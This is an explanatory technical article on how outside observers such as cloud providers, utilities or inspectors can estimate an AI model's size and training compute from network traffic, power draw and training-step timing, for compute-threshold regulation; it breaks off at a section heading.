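# Estimating model size and training compute from network traffic and step timing

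## What an outside observer measures and wants to know

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialized chips that work on a single job for weeks or months. Many rent the chips from a cloud provider, which keeps the machines running but does not look at the customer's code, data or model. The provider does record how many chips each customer holds, for how long, and how much data moves between the machines. An outsider can use these records to estimate roughly how large a model is and how much computation went into it. These estimates are useful to regulators because some rules, including the EU's AI Act, attach duties to a model once its training passes a set amount of computation.

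Suppose a customer rents 1,024 machines with eight chips in each. For sixty days, the provider's network switches record a burst of traffic starting every six seconds, in which every machine sends many gigabytes, with a few seconds of light traffic between bursts. An observer with these records wants to know how large the model is and how much computation the customer has used. The figures are invented, but real training jobs show a similar pattern. *Understanding Communication Characteristics of Distributed Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the traffic of several jobs and found an on-off shape that recurred in every cycle. The sixty-day duration is also realistic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that large runs usually last two to four months.

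### One training step

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It consists of layers, and each layer multiplies its input by large tables of adjustable numbers called parameters. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Training adjusts the parameters in a repeating cycle, and engineers call each pass through the cycle a step or an iteration.

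A training step starts with a batch of text. In the forward pass, the batch runs through the layers from first to last, and the model makes a prediction at each token. The training program compares the predictions with the actual text and computes one number, the loss, that measures how wrong they were. The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each parameter that took part, which is how the loss would change if that parameter shifted slightly. Finally, the program moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step begins with new text.

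One copy of the model would take far too long to process the data, so a large job runs many copies, or replicas, each on its own slice of the batch. At the end of the backward pass, every replica holds different gradients because it processed different text. The replicas have to combine these gradients before updating their parameters, commonly with an all-reduce, an operation that sums an array held on many chips and leaves the sum on each of them. All replicas then make the same update and start the next step with identical parameters. Because no replica can start the next step until the exchange finishes, thousands of chips stay synchronized, and the provider's switches log a burst of traffic every six seconds.

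### Four ways to split the job

In data parallelism, replicas of the model run on different slices of the batch. The other ways of splitting a job exist mostly because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory.

Tensor parallelism divides the multiplication inside a layer among several chips, which must exchange partial results repeatedly during the forward and backward passes. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, which send intermediate results forward and gradients back one micro-batch (a slice of the replica's share) at a time. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so each token is sent to the chips that hold its experts. Large jobs combine several of these methods, so one replica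 may cover dozens of chips.

Tensor parallelism sends far more traffic than pipeline parallelism or the gradient exchange. When Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 32 chips, one chip sent about 85 gigabytes in a single step for tensor parallelism, about 1 gigabyte for the pipeline, and 741 megabytes to combine gradients. Engineers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside one machine, where the links are fastest. Network switches cannot observe it there, as Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMPrism*. The gradient exchange is easier to observe. It also stayed inside the machines in the 32-chip test, because there were only four replicas to connect, but a job with hundreds of replicas has to send it across the network.

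### What a step costs

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication, used to train a model. A short derivation links this number to the model's size.

Take one layer with a table of n parameters and pass one token through it. Each parameter enters into one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs 2n FLOP. The backward pass involves two products of the same size. One gives the gradients of the layer's parameters. The other gives the gradients of the layer's input, which the layer before it needs for its own backward pass. That makes 4n more, and 6n in all, the same three terms of 2n that appear in the appendix of *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data. Summing over the layers gives the usual rule:

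training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the whole run. A single step with a batch of B tokens costs 6 × N × B.

In a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters, those used to process any one token. Adding experts makes the model larger but leaves the compute per token about the same, as long as each token is still routed to the same number of experts.

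The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with others in the same text, because that work depends on the length of the text as well as on the parameters. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, also leaves it out, because attention typically took less than 10% of the compute in the models it compared. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, attention takes as much compute as everything else only when the text is eight times as long, in tokens, as the model is wide, or about 64,000 tokens for a model 8,192 numbers wide. Erben and colleagues checked the rule on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties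 in an outside estimate.

The rule counts the operations a model requires. What a provider owns is chips, and chips never deliver all the operations their data sheets promise. The peak rate, F, is the most FLOP per second a chip can do at a given numerical precision. For Nvidia's H100 it is about 10¹⁵ with 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit numbers typically double it. Real jobs fall well short, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Model FLOP utilization, U, is the share of the peak that goes into operations the model requires. For G chips and a step that lasts T seconds,

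U = (6 × N × B) / (G × F × T)

A chip can be busy all day and still have a low U, largely because memory is limited. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and How To Scale Your Model calculates that a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192 would have to store 84 terabytes of them for a batch of 4 million tokens. Developers therefore often discard most of these results and recompute them during the backward pass. The repeated work occupies the chip and draws power, but it does not count towards U.

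### Who is observing

The cloud provider can see more than any other outsider without special arrangements. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reviews what providers already collect. To bill customers, they log which hardware each one holds and for how many hours, and they also log power consumption and network use between machines for maintenance. They do not normally keep or inspect the customer's code, data or training settings. Even when customers rent "bare metal" machines, on which they run all the software themselves, the provider controls the network.

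Switch logs can be quite detailed. Jiang and colleagues describe a common tool that copies traffic headers from a switch to a separate server and produces a flow record of each transfer's source, destination, start time, size and duration, but not its content. Their own system has used such records since October 2024 to diagnose slow training jobs on a production platform. The records don't show how a customer's machines are divided into jobs, so the provider knows which machines the customer rents but has to work out from the traffic which chips belong together.

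A landlord who leases out space and electricity has much less data, perhaps only from a power meter. Power use still shows the timing of the training steps. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins et al., 2026) reports that an H100's power draw falls by about 80% almost instantly when it stops computing to communicate. A job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts, with a drop every few seconds at the end of each step. One power trace used in the paper repeated almost identically every 22 seconds. The pattern can even be visible to the utility. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a cycle of about 0.40 Hz, or one every 2.5 seconds, in a year of grid measurements by the power company Dominion. Engineers first mistook it for a stability problem, but it came from computing workloads. However, a meter at the grid connection records only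 total power, and a fall in computing work can look the same there as a switch to backup power. From power data alone, an observer may be able to estimate the step period and a rough upper limit on the number of chips, but not the size of the gradient exchange.

An inspector whom the operator admits could collect more data than other outside observers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses devices that tap the links between chips, separate power sensors, logs from security features inside the chips, and interviews with staff. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking. Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Inspectors matter most where a developer runs its own data center, because the provider and the customer are then the same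 company and no independent party holds the switch logs.

### From the measurements to the model

The provider in the example may be able to read three quantities from its records. The allocation, G, is the number of chips in the job, which is 8,192 if the customer is running only one job. The step period, T, is six seconds. The synchronization volume, V, is the number of bytes a chip sends per step to combine gradients and redistribute parameters among replicas. The provider wants to know the parameter count N, the batch size B and the total training compute.

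Total compute is the easiest quantity to estimate. It is the number of chips multiplied by their peak rate, the utilization and the running time. If the chips are H100s working with 16-bit numbers, sixty days at peak would come to 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues put typical utilization between 20% and 60%, which gives a range of about 0.8 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with 1.7 × 10²⁵ at 40%. This calculation uses neither T nor V. But as Heim and colleagues note, the compute a customer consumes is only an upper bound on any single workload, since the same chips could be training several smaller models or answering users' queries. The traffic helps distinguish these cases, because chips that all combine gradients in the same rhythm are probably training one model.

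The observer can also use the step period to estimate the compute of a single step. Running 8,192 chips for six seconds at 40% of peak gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This has to equal 6 × N × B, where N is the number of parameters and B is the batch size in tokens, so the observer can work out the product of N and B but not either value alone. For example, the timing fits both a model with 200 billion parameters and a batch of 16 million tokens and one with 400 billion parameters and a batch of 8 million.

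The observer can estimate N from V because the size of the gradient exchange depends on the number of parameters and hardly at all on the number of tokens. A replica ends up with one gradient per parameter, however many tokens it processes. Dividing bytes per step by bytes per parameter therefore gives N, the parameter count. Each chip sends gradients only for the parameters it holds, so the observer has to add up the traffic from all the chips that make up one replica. Dividing the compute per step by 6N then gives B. Multiplying 6 × N × B by the 864,000 steps in sixty days returns the same total as before, but this doesn't verify the total, because B was calculated from the same assumed utilization.

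The argument depends on five premises:

1. The replicas exchange every gradient exactly once per step.
2. The observer knows how many bytes each parameter adds to the exchange.
3. The exchange crosses links that the observer can measure.
4. Every parameter does work on every token, so that the N behind the traffic is also the N behind the compute.
5. The observer knows the utilization, and the peak rate to which it applies.

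The three estimates rely on different sets of premises. The parameter count needs premises 1 to 3, so a bad guess about utilization would not affect it. Total compute needs only premise 5 if the observer already knows that the chips are training one model. The batch size needs all five, and an error in either the parameter count or the utilization, such as a factor of two, throws it off by the same factor.

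## Parameter count from synchronization volume

A 16-bit gradient takes up 2 bytes, but a chip usually sends more than 2 bytes per parameter in each step, because combining gradients takes several transfers and some training software also sends the parameters themselves. To calculate the parameter count, N, from the synchronization volume, V, the observer needs to know how many bytes the chip sends per parameter. This can be 4, 6, 8 or considerably more, depending on the method.

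### The ring all-reduce

In the simplest case, each of d chips holds a complete replica of the model. After the backward pass, each chip has an array of gradients that takes up S bytes, and every chip needs the sum of all d arrays. With a ring all-reduce, each chip sends less than 2S bytes to compute this sum. If each chip instead sent its whole array to all the others, it would send (d − 1) × S bytes, which is nearly 1,000S with a thousand replicas.

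The software arranges the chips in a ring, in which each chip sends only to the next one, and cuts every array into d equal pieces. The exchange starts with a reduce-scatter. In the first round, chip 1 sends its piece 1 to chip 2, chip 2 sends its piece 2 to chip 3, and so on around the ring. Each chip adds the piece it receives to its own version of that piece and sends the result on in the next round. After d − 1 rounds, each chip holds one piece of the gradient summed over all d chips. The chips then perform an all-gather, passing the finished pieces around the ring for another d − 1 rounds until every chip has all of them.

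A chip therefore sends 2 × (d − 1) pieces of S/d bytes each:

V = 2 × (d − 1)/d × S

With four chips and an array of 100 megabytes, each chip sends six pieces of 25 megabytes, or 150 megabytes in total. The array holds one gradient per parameter, so S = N × q, where q is the number of bytes per gradient. Solving for N gives

N = V × d / (2 × (d − 1) × q)

When there are many replicas, their exact number has little effect on the estimate. The factor 2(d − 1)/d is 1 for two replicas, 1.75 for eight and 1.97 for 64. An observer who knows only that a job has more than 32 replicas can use 2 and be wrong by about 3% at most.

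Some all-reduces use a tree instead of a ring. Chips send partial sums up the tree to a root, and the root sends the total back down, so chips in the middle send more than chips at the ends. Nvidia's communication library typically uses trees for messages below 1 or 2 megabytes and rings for larger ones, according to *Understanding LLM Communication* (Borzyk, 2026), a master's thesis from Heidelberg University. With either pattern, the chips send a total of 2 × (d − 1) × S bytes. An observer can therefore divide the whole job's traffic by 2(d − 1) to get S without knowing which pattern the software used.

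### Sharded training

Keeping a whole replica on every chip takes a lot of memory. The parameters of a 175-billion-parameter model take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. The chip also needs room for the gradients and the optimizer state, which is the extra data the update rule keeps for each parameter. In fully sharded data parallelism, each chip permanently stores only a 1/d share of the parameters, gradients and optimizer state, and fetches other parameters from other chips when it needs them.

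*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes the sequence for one block of layers. The chips gather the block's full parameters for the forward pass and discard them afterwards. They gather them again for the backward pass and then reduce-scatter the gradients. Each chip ends up with the summed gradients for the parameters it stores, and since it updates only those, the gradients need no all-gather. That leaves two gathers and one scatter, each of which costs (d − 1)/d arrays:

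V = 3 × (d − 1)/d × S

This is 50% more than an all-reduce, the same increase that Borzyk gives. An observer who mistook fully sharded training for a 16-bit all-reduce would overestimate the parameter count by 50%.

Several variants fall in between. If the software shards only the optimizer state, the chips reduce-scatter the gradients, each chip updates its share of the parameters, and an all-gather distributes the new values. This transfers two arrays, like an all-reduce. A fully sharded job can also keep the gathered parameters from the forward pass until the backward pass. This saves one gather, so the job again transfers two arrays, but it uses more memory.

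The volume can also depend on how the job processes its batch. If a chip's share of the batch is too large for its memory, the chip works through it in micro-batches, adds up the gradients and updates the parameters once at the end. Engineers call this gradient accumulation. It makes no difference to a plain all-reduce, because the software can wait until the last micro-batch before it exchanges anything. But a fully sharded job that discards its gathered parameters has to gather them twice for every micro-batch. With m micro-batches and a single scatter at the end,

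V = (2m + 1) × (d − 1)/d × S

and if the job also scatters gradients after every micro-batch, the factor is 3m. For eight micro-batches, that makes 17 or 24 arrays instead of three. An observer who assumed three would overestimate the parameter count by a factor of about six or eight. The volume in such a job also depends on the batch, since a larger batch usually means more micro-batches. The software can avoid the repetition by holding on to the full parameters between micro-batches, but then it loses most of the memory that sharding saved.

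Finally, parameters and gradients may travel at different precisions, so gathers and scatters may carry different numbers of bytes per value. *NIXT* (Jia, Das and colleagues, 2026) and other recent studies of large jobs record the two separately. *SS-HSDP* (2026) describes a setup for PyTorch, a widely used training library, in which chips gather parameters at 16 bits but convert gradients to 32 bits before summing them. Each parameter then adds 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 bytes of traffic per step, compared with 6 if everything travels at 16 bits.

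### Adding up the slices

Large models rarely fit the simple case of one replica per chip. If a job splits each replica into p pipeline stages and divides every layer among t chips, a chip holds roughly N/(p × t) parameters and exchanges gradients only for those. For a ring all-reduce, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, give a formula that amounts to

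V = 2 × (d − 1)/d × q × N/(p × t)

The observer has to multiply the per-chip result by p × t, the number of chips in a replica. Suppose the customer with 8,192 chips is training a 400-billion-parameter model and spreads each replica over 128 chips, giving 64 replicas. Each chip holds about 3.1 billion parameters and, with 16-bit gradients, sends 12.3 gigabytes per step. An observer who knows the layout can work backwards from 12.3 gigabytes to 400 billion parameters, but one who thinks a replica covers 64 chips will get about 200 billion.

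An observer who adds up the traffic of all 8,192 chips still needs to know the number of replicas, d, because calculating N means dividing the total, 101 terabytes per step, by 2 × (d − 1) × q. The total does help when the slices are uneven. For example, a chip in the first pipeline stage often holds part of the table that turns tokens into numbers as well as its share of the layers, so it sends more than a chip in a middle stage.

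The observer therefore needs to know which chips form a replica, and can infer this from which chips send data to each other. The observer also needs this communication pattern to exclude tensor and pipeline traffic from V. The size of that traffic depends on the amount of text and the width of the model, so counting it as gradients would lead the observer to overestimate the model's size.

### Sums inside a server or a switch

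The formulas count everything a chip sends, but traffic measured at a network switch includes only what leaves the server. Borzyk gives a bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second for an H100's links inside the server, counting both directions, and 50 for a current network port. Communication software therefore tries to do as much of the summing as possible inside the server.

In a server with eight chips that each hold a full replica, the chips can first run a reduce-scatter among themselves, which leaves each with the server's total for an eighth of the array. Each chip then exchanges only that eighth with its counterparts in the other servers, and a final all-gather inside the server reassembles the array. With many servers, a chip sends about S/4 bytes over the network instead of 2S. An observer who applied the ring formula to each chip's network traffic would underestimate the model's size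 by a factor of eight. A plain ring has the same effect on average if it runs through all eight chips of a server before moving on to the next, because only one link in eight then crosses the network.

Counting bytes per server removes much of this problem. With eight local replicas, the server sends about 2S bytes in total. If the server instead holds a single replica, divided among its eight chips by tensor parallelism, each chip sends 2S/8 and the server again sends 2S. In both cases, the server sends about twice the size of the gradients for the distinct parameters it holds. The observer needs to know how many servers it takes to hold one full model, but not which arrangement the customer uses.

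Sharded training has a similar two-level form. *TorchTitan* (2024), a paper on PyTorch training software, describes hybrid sharding, in which a group of chips shares one copy of the model and several such groups combine their gradients with an all-reduce. If each group fits inside a server, all the parameter gathers stay within the server and only the all-reduce reaches the network. In *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), the inner group is a "supernode", a larger unit with fast internal links, and there is about a tenth as much bandwidth between supernodes as inside them. An observer measuring traffic between supernodes or racks would therefore count each supernode or rack as one unit.

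Switches can also sum the arrays. Each chip sends its array to the switch once, and the switch sends back the total. The chip then sends S bytes instead of 2S, so the ring formula would give half the true parameter count. Further up the network, a link may carry a single summed array for all the chips below it. *Network Traffic Characteristics of Machine Learning Frameworks Under the Microscope* (Zerwas, Aykurt et al., 2021) lists several proposals for this kind of summing. The provider runs the switches and should know whether they sum arrays, but an inspector who receives only traffic totals would have to ask.

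### One reading, several models

Suppose the observer has settled all of these questions. Each chip sends 280 gigabytes per step, counting all its links, there are many replicas, and the job uses no tensor or pipeline parallelism. The reading still fits models of very different sizes:

| How the chips synchronize | Bytes sent per parameter | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All-reduce at 16 bits | 4 | 70 billion |
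| Fully sharded, everything at 16 bits | 6 | 47 billion |
| Sharded optimizer state, 32-bit gradients, 16-bit parameters | 6 | 47 billion |
| All-reduce at 32 bits | 8 | 35 billion |
| Fully sharded, 32-bit gradients, 16-bit parameters | 8 | 35 billion |
| Fully sharded at 16 bits, four micro-batches, one gradient scatter | 18 | 16 billion |

The quickest way to shorten the list is to check which candidates fit in the chips' memory. With an all-reduce, every chip has to hold the whole model. For 70 billion parameters, that means 140 gigabytes of parameters and another 140 of gradients, but an H100 has only 80 gigabytes. The 32-bit all-reduce also needs too much, with 70 gigabytes for the parameters and 140 for the gradients. Sharding only the optimizer state doesn't help enough, since 47 billion parameters take up 94 gigabytes at 16 bits. If the provider knows that the chips are H100s, only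 the fully sharded candidates remain, and the largest of them has 47 billion parameters. On chips with several hundred gigabytes of memory, more candidates would remain.

The timing of traffic within a step also helps show whether a job is sharded. A job that uses an all-reduce has no gradients to send until the backward pass begins. In Borzyk's data-parallel runs, all the communication came in bursts at the end of the step. A fully sharded job also has to gather parameters during the forward pass, so a chip that sends a lot of data early in the step is probably using some form of sharding. However, a job that shards only its optimizer state may look similar if it distributes the updated parameters during the next forward pass.

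The observer can tell the 47-billion candidate from the 35-billion one by comparing traffic in the forward and backward passes. If everything travels at 16 bits, the forward pass carries one of three equal transfers, or 93 of the 280 gigabytes. If the gradients travel at 32 bits, it carries 2 of every 8 bytes, or 70 gigabytes. The comparison only works if the observer can find where the forward pass ends. Gradient accumulation should be easier to recognize, because the gathers repeat for every micro-batch and the observer can count them.

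An observer can't infer a model's size from the size of its messages alone. Training software groups gradients into buckets before sending them, and one PyTorch tool that Li and colleagues tested in 2024 used a bucket size of 25 megabytes. Jia and colleagues logged training runs of two Nvidia models, one with 15 billion parameters and one with 340 billion, and the main messages between servers were 13 to 27 megabytes in both.

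But transfer sizes can indicate numerical precision. If a fully sharded job makes three transfers for the same block of layers and the third is twice as large as each of the others, the gradients are probably being sent at 32 bits. A message that holds a single layer of known size is better evidence. The largest message Li and colleagues recorded for VGG16, an older image-recognition model, was 392 megabytes. The model's biggest layer has about 103 million parameters, which works out to 4 bytes each. For an unknown model, the observer would first have to guess the layer's size.

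None of these clues helps much if training synchronizes rarely or compresses its gradients, because either practice violates the first premise, that the replicas exchange every gradient exactly once per step.

### Formulas against measured traffic

Few studies have compared the formulas with actual traffic. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on how training produces network traffic, the effect of a model's parameters on communication volume is still poorly documented. Most available measurements come from software logs on the training machines, which record what the program asked the communication library to do, whereas a provider would see bytes on the network.

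Zerwas and colleagues came closest to the provider's position. They connected four servers with one chip each to an ordinary network switch, trained four image-recognition models of 14 to 171 megabytes, and captured the packets. In the ring configuration, each server sent its neighbour an average of 566 gigabytes over a whole run. The formula gives 530 gigabytes, based on about 3,900 steps (20 passes through 50,000 images, with 256 images per step), an average model size of 90.5 megabytes, and a ring of four, in which each server sends 1.5 times the array per step. The measured volume is 7% higher, and packet headers could account for some of the difference. Switching to another communication library or another optimizer did not change the volume. The formula fits these measurements well, but the models were thousands of times smaller than today's large language models, and each fitted on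 a single chip.

The 2024 study by Li and colleagues tested language models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, split across 4 to 32 chips. In most of the tests, its formulas were about 90% accurate for computation and communication times and their ratios, but that figure doesn't cover the volumes an observer would use. A better test of the volume formula is the 741-megabyte gradient message from the 3-billion-parameter run, in which each replica covered eight chips. The study's other message sizes make sense only if a megabyte means 1,048,576 bytes, so the message was about 777 million bytes and held 388 million 16-bit gradients. Multiplying by the eight chips gives 3.1 billion parameters, while the study's own formula for the size of such a model gives 2.7 billion.

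The difference comes from the uneven slices. The chip belonged to the first of four pipeline stages. If that stage held 14 of the model's 54 layers, plus the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, the chip's share would be almost exactly 388 million parameters. The message size is therefore as expected, but an observer who assumed this chip was typical would overestimate the model's size by 15%.

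In their 2025 follow-up, Li and colleagues trained models with up to 145 billion parameters, some on Nvidia's H-series chips, and raised the accuracy to about 95%, again for times and ratios. They also compared predicted and measured volumes for three models of 39 to 145 billion parameters, which matched. These results are limited evidence for an outside observer, because more than 99% of the traffic came from tensor parallelism and most of the accuracy tests used only two replicas. With two replicas, the factor 2(d − 1)/d equals 1, so these runs could not show whether the factor is correct for more replicas.

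Borzyk compared predicted and logged volumes for each way of splitting a job, using small models on four chips in a single server. Over ten steps, the data-parallel formula predicted 1.51 gigabytes per chip, 5% less than the 1.59 logged. The pipeline formula matched the total for all four chips to within 1%, but not the amounts for individual chips. For tensor and expert parallelism, the logged volumes were 2.75 and 4.1 times the predictions. Borzyk concludes that modellers can use the data-parallel formula as it stands and the pipeline formula for totals, but that the tensor and expert formulas need correction factors of about three and four.

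A recalculation from the thesis's own settings suggests that the close data-parallel match is partly luck, because two errors nearly cancel. The original calculation leaves out about 26 million of the model's 76.6 million parameters, which belong to its token and position tables. It also compares two different quantities. The formula predicts the bytes a chip sends, but the log records the size of the array that the program passes to the library, and in a ring of four a chip sends 1.5 times that size. At 2 bytes each, 76.6 million gradients make an array of 153 million bytes. The log shows 5.72 gigabytes of all-reduces in total, or 0.143 gigabytes per chip and step. That is also about 153 million bytes if a gigabyte here means 1,073,741,824 bytes, which would fit the larger megabyte that the thesis uses for other logged messages. The array therefore has the expected size, but this comparison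 does not test the ring factor.

The tensor-parallel gap mostly disappears as well. Borzyk's prediction counts four micro-batches per step, but splitting a batch of 64 examples into micro-batches of four gives 16. With eight layers and four all-reduces per layer, four chips should log 20,480 all-reduces in ten steps, and they logged more than 20,000 messages of the expected size. The formula seems about right, and the prediction was too low because it used the wrong micro-batch count.

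The expert-parallel gap is harder to explain. Precision may account for part of it. All-reduce traffic was 11.43 gigabytes, twice the 5.72 in the data-parallel run, which is consistent with a change from 16-bit to 32-bit gradients. Such a change is plausible because the model also used a different number format. The number of expert layers may account for another part, since the thesis counts four, but every second layer of a 16-layer model would make eight. Most of the traffic, however, consisted of tokens travelling to and from the experts. An observer has to exclude this token traffic from V in any case, and V in a mixture-of-experts model reflects total parameters, not active ones.

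Logs can mislead in other ways. When Borzyk sharded the optimizer state, the logged total fell by 67%, although in theory the volume should have stayed the same. The thesis describes the drop as a gain in efficiency, but the log may count only the quarter of the array that each of the four chips keeps. That would explain why the scatters came to 1.43 gigabytes, exactly a quarter of the 5.72 gigabytes that the all-reduces had taken before. An inspector who receives such logs from a developer would need to know what each entry counts before using it in a formula.

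In the largest of the recent measurements, Jia and colleagues logged communication for the 340-billion-parameter model on 2,048 H100s, arranged as 32 replicas of 64 chips each. Reduce-scatters made up 58.5% of the logged bytes and all-gathers 41.2%, so almost none came from all-reduces. About 70% of the bytes crossed the network, and the rest stayed inside servers. The chips that combined gradients were all in different servers, so the main data-parallel traffic was visible from outside. But the logging tool samples operations instead of recording all of them, so the totals are incomplete and can't be used to check how close an observer's estimate would have come to 340 billion parameters.

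### Estimating size from a model's public interface

Once a developer has released a model, outsiders can also try to estimate its size by sending it queries. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called NightVision that needs only the probability of each token the model produces and the time it takes to respond, both obtained from the public interface.

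NightVision first estimates the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that passes from one layer to the next. The model uses the last layer's list to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the width is 4,096, the scores for any number of prompts can vary in at most 4,096 independent directions, so counting the directions gives the width. Interfaces now typically reveal only the probability of the token the model picked. Ellis and colleagues therefore sent unusual prompts, such as strings of mixed scripts and symbols, repeatedly until all the prompts had produced many of the same tokens. They then measured how long the model took to produce its first token for inputs of different lengths. This time depends on both the width and the number of layers, so they could use the width to estimate the number of layers and then the number of parameters.

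On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimated parameter count was off by about 53% on average, even with an accurate width. The method requires more than 200 billion tokens of queries for models with billions of parameters.

An error of 53% in either direction would turn 47 billion parameters into 22 or 72 billion, so NightVision could not reliably separate the 35-, 47- and 70-billion candidates from the traffic example. An observer who knows the layout, the precision and the type of sharding can expect a considerably more accurate estimate from network traffic, and can make it during training. NightVision can be used only after the model is publicly available, but it requires no cooperation from the data center. Its errors are unrelated to how the chips synchronized, so it could still help expose a large mistake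 in a traffic estimate, such as a factor of eight from sums inside the servers.

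## Step period and parallel layout from network flow records

To calculate a parameter count from traffic, an observer needs to know how much a job sends per step and how many chips hold one copy of the model. The observer can get both from flow records, because a training job sends nearly the same messages between the same chips in every step.

### Why the traffic repeats

Before a run starts, engineers decide which chips hold which slice of the model, and the training software keeps to that layout. The number of parameters doesn't change during training, so the gradient messages stay the same size. Micro-batches usually contain a fixed number of tokens, so the pipeline messages stay the same size too. In mixture-of-experts models, some messages vary in size because the number of tokens sent to each expert changes from step to step.

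*TOPOOPT* (Wang, Khazraee and colleagues, 2022) documented this regularity in traces from hundreds of training jobs on Meta's production clusters. Most of the jobs used between 32 and 700 chips and ran for more than ten hours. For four of the jobs, the paper mapped how much data each server sent to every other server. Each job's map was identical in every step throughout training. All four maps contained the pattern of a ring all-reduce, and the rest of the traffic depended on how engineers had split the model.

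The same model can produce very different traffic maps depending on how it is laid out across servers. Wang and colleagues calculated the traffic for a 22-gigabyte recommendation model on 16 servers. With a full replica on every server, the all-reduce moves 44 gigabytes per step. If each of the model's four big tables is instead on its own server and only the rest is replicated, the largest transfer is 4 gigabytes. An observer who ignored the layout could easily mistake these for two models of very different sizes.

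*FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) already uses the repetition of traffic from step to step to find faulty links, since a port whose traffic differs from its traffic in previous steps probably has a problem. Training traffic is also quite unlike ordinary cloud traffic. *Alibaba HPN*, a talk on the network Alibaba built for language models, describes a few periodic bursts of around 400 gigabits per second on each server during training, compared with millions of small flows in general cloud computing.

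A regular rhythm doesn't prove that a job is training a model. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of a shared cluster, recorded traffic between chips inside servers and found a neuroscience job with bursts about once a minute, inside a larger cycle of about 17 minutes. Many scientific programs alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so an observer would need other evidence, such as the type of customer or the chips' power draw, to rule them out.

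Step times also vary within a real training job. *Holmes* (Yao, Hu et al.) measured training on tens of thousands of chips at Tencent and found that some steps took more than twice the normal time. An observer should therefore use the median to estimate the typical step period, T. Counting the bursts is a better way to find the number of steps in a run, because dividing the running time by the median would give too many.

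### Reconstructing a job from its flows

Jiang and colleagues, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, built LLMPrism to diagnose slow training jobs without access to the customer's software. The program uses only flow records to identify which chips form a job, when each step ends and which chips are counterparts in different replicas.

LLMPrism first links any two chips that exchange traffic, then follows the links to find groups with no connections to other chips. A single job usually appears as several such groups. In many training clusters, every chip in a server has its own network card, and over the network chip 1 sends only to chip 1 in other servers. This is because, if chip 1 has data for chip 2 in another server, the software first passes the data to chip 2 in its own server, over the faster internal links, and then sends it across the network (Liu, Qian and colleagues,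 2025, *SkeletonHunter*). For the customer with 1,024 servers, the switch records would show eight separate groups, each with one chip from every server. LLMPrism merges groups that occupy the same servers, which gives one job of 8,192 chips.

This rule might wrongly merge two jobs that share the same servers, but that should be uncommon for large jobs, which tend to take whole servers. On Alibaba's platform, about 83% of customers' containers have eight network cards, the usual number in a training server, and about 9% have four.

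LLMPrism then divides the flows between each pair of chips into steps using change-point detection, a statistical method that finds when a series changes behavior. Two chips that exchange gradients make many transfers in quick succession and then pause until the next step. Change-point detection finds the step boundaries from the job's own traffic, so it doesn't need a fixed minimum pause length. A minimum that suits six-second steps would miss every boundary in a job with one-second steps.

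LLMPrism then separates pipeline traffic from gradient traffic. It labels a pair pipeline-parallel if all of the pair's flows are the same size, and data-parallel otherwise. Chips in a pipeline send the intermediate results of one micro-batch at a time, and the size of each message is the number of tokens multiplied by the model's width and the bytes per value. Chips send gradients in buckets, and these messages vary in size because layers differ in size and rarely fill the buckets evenly.

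Some labels will be wrong, for instance if the records contain only a few flows for a pair. LLMPrism corrects them using the fact that data parallelism is transitive. If chips A and B hold the same slice of the model, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. A pipeline label on the pair A–C contradicts the other two labels, so LLMPrism changes it to data-parallel.

Finally, the program marks the end of each step where its data-parallel burst ends. The time between consecutive marks is the step period.

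An observer can use the corrected labels to work out how large a replica is. Suppose the customer is training the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example with 64 replicas of 128 chips, each a pipeline of 16 servers. Every chip then belongs to a data-parallel group of 64 chips in 64 different servers. The observer can divide the 1,024 servers by 64 to get 16 servers per replica.

Counting servers is safer here than counting chips, because tensor parallelism inside a server doesn't appear in switch records. Each server's gradient traffic is about the same however its eight chips divide the work, so the observer can multiply the parameter count implied by one server's traffic by 16.

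Wrong labels do the most harm for small models with large batches. In *MonkeyTree* (2026), a paper on reducing network congestion, data-parallel traffic on 128 chips was 7.5 times as large as pipeline traffic for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 29.4 times as large for GPT-3. Counting all the pipeline traffic as gradients would inflate the parameter counts by about 13% and 3%, respectively. In the 3-billion-parameter run that Li and colleagues measured, however, the pipeline sent more than the gradient exchange did, so the same mistake would more than double the estimate.

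### How accurate the reconstruction is

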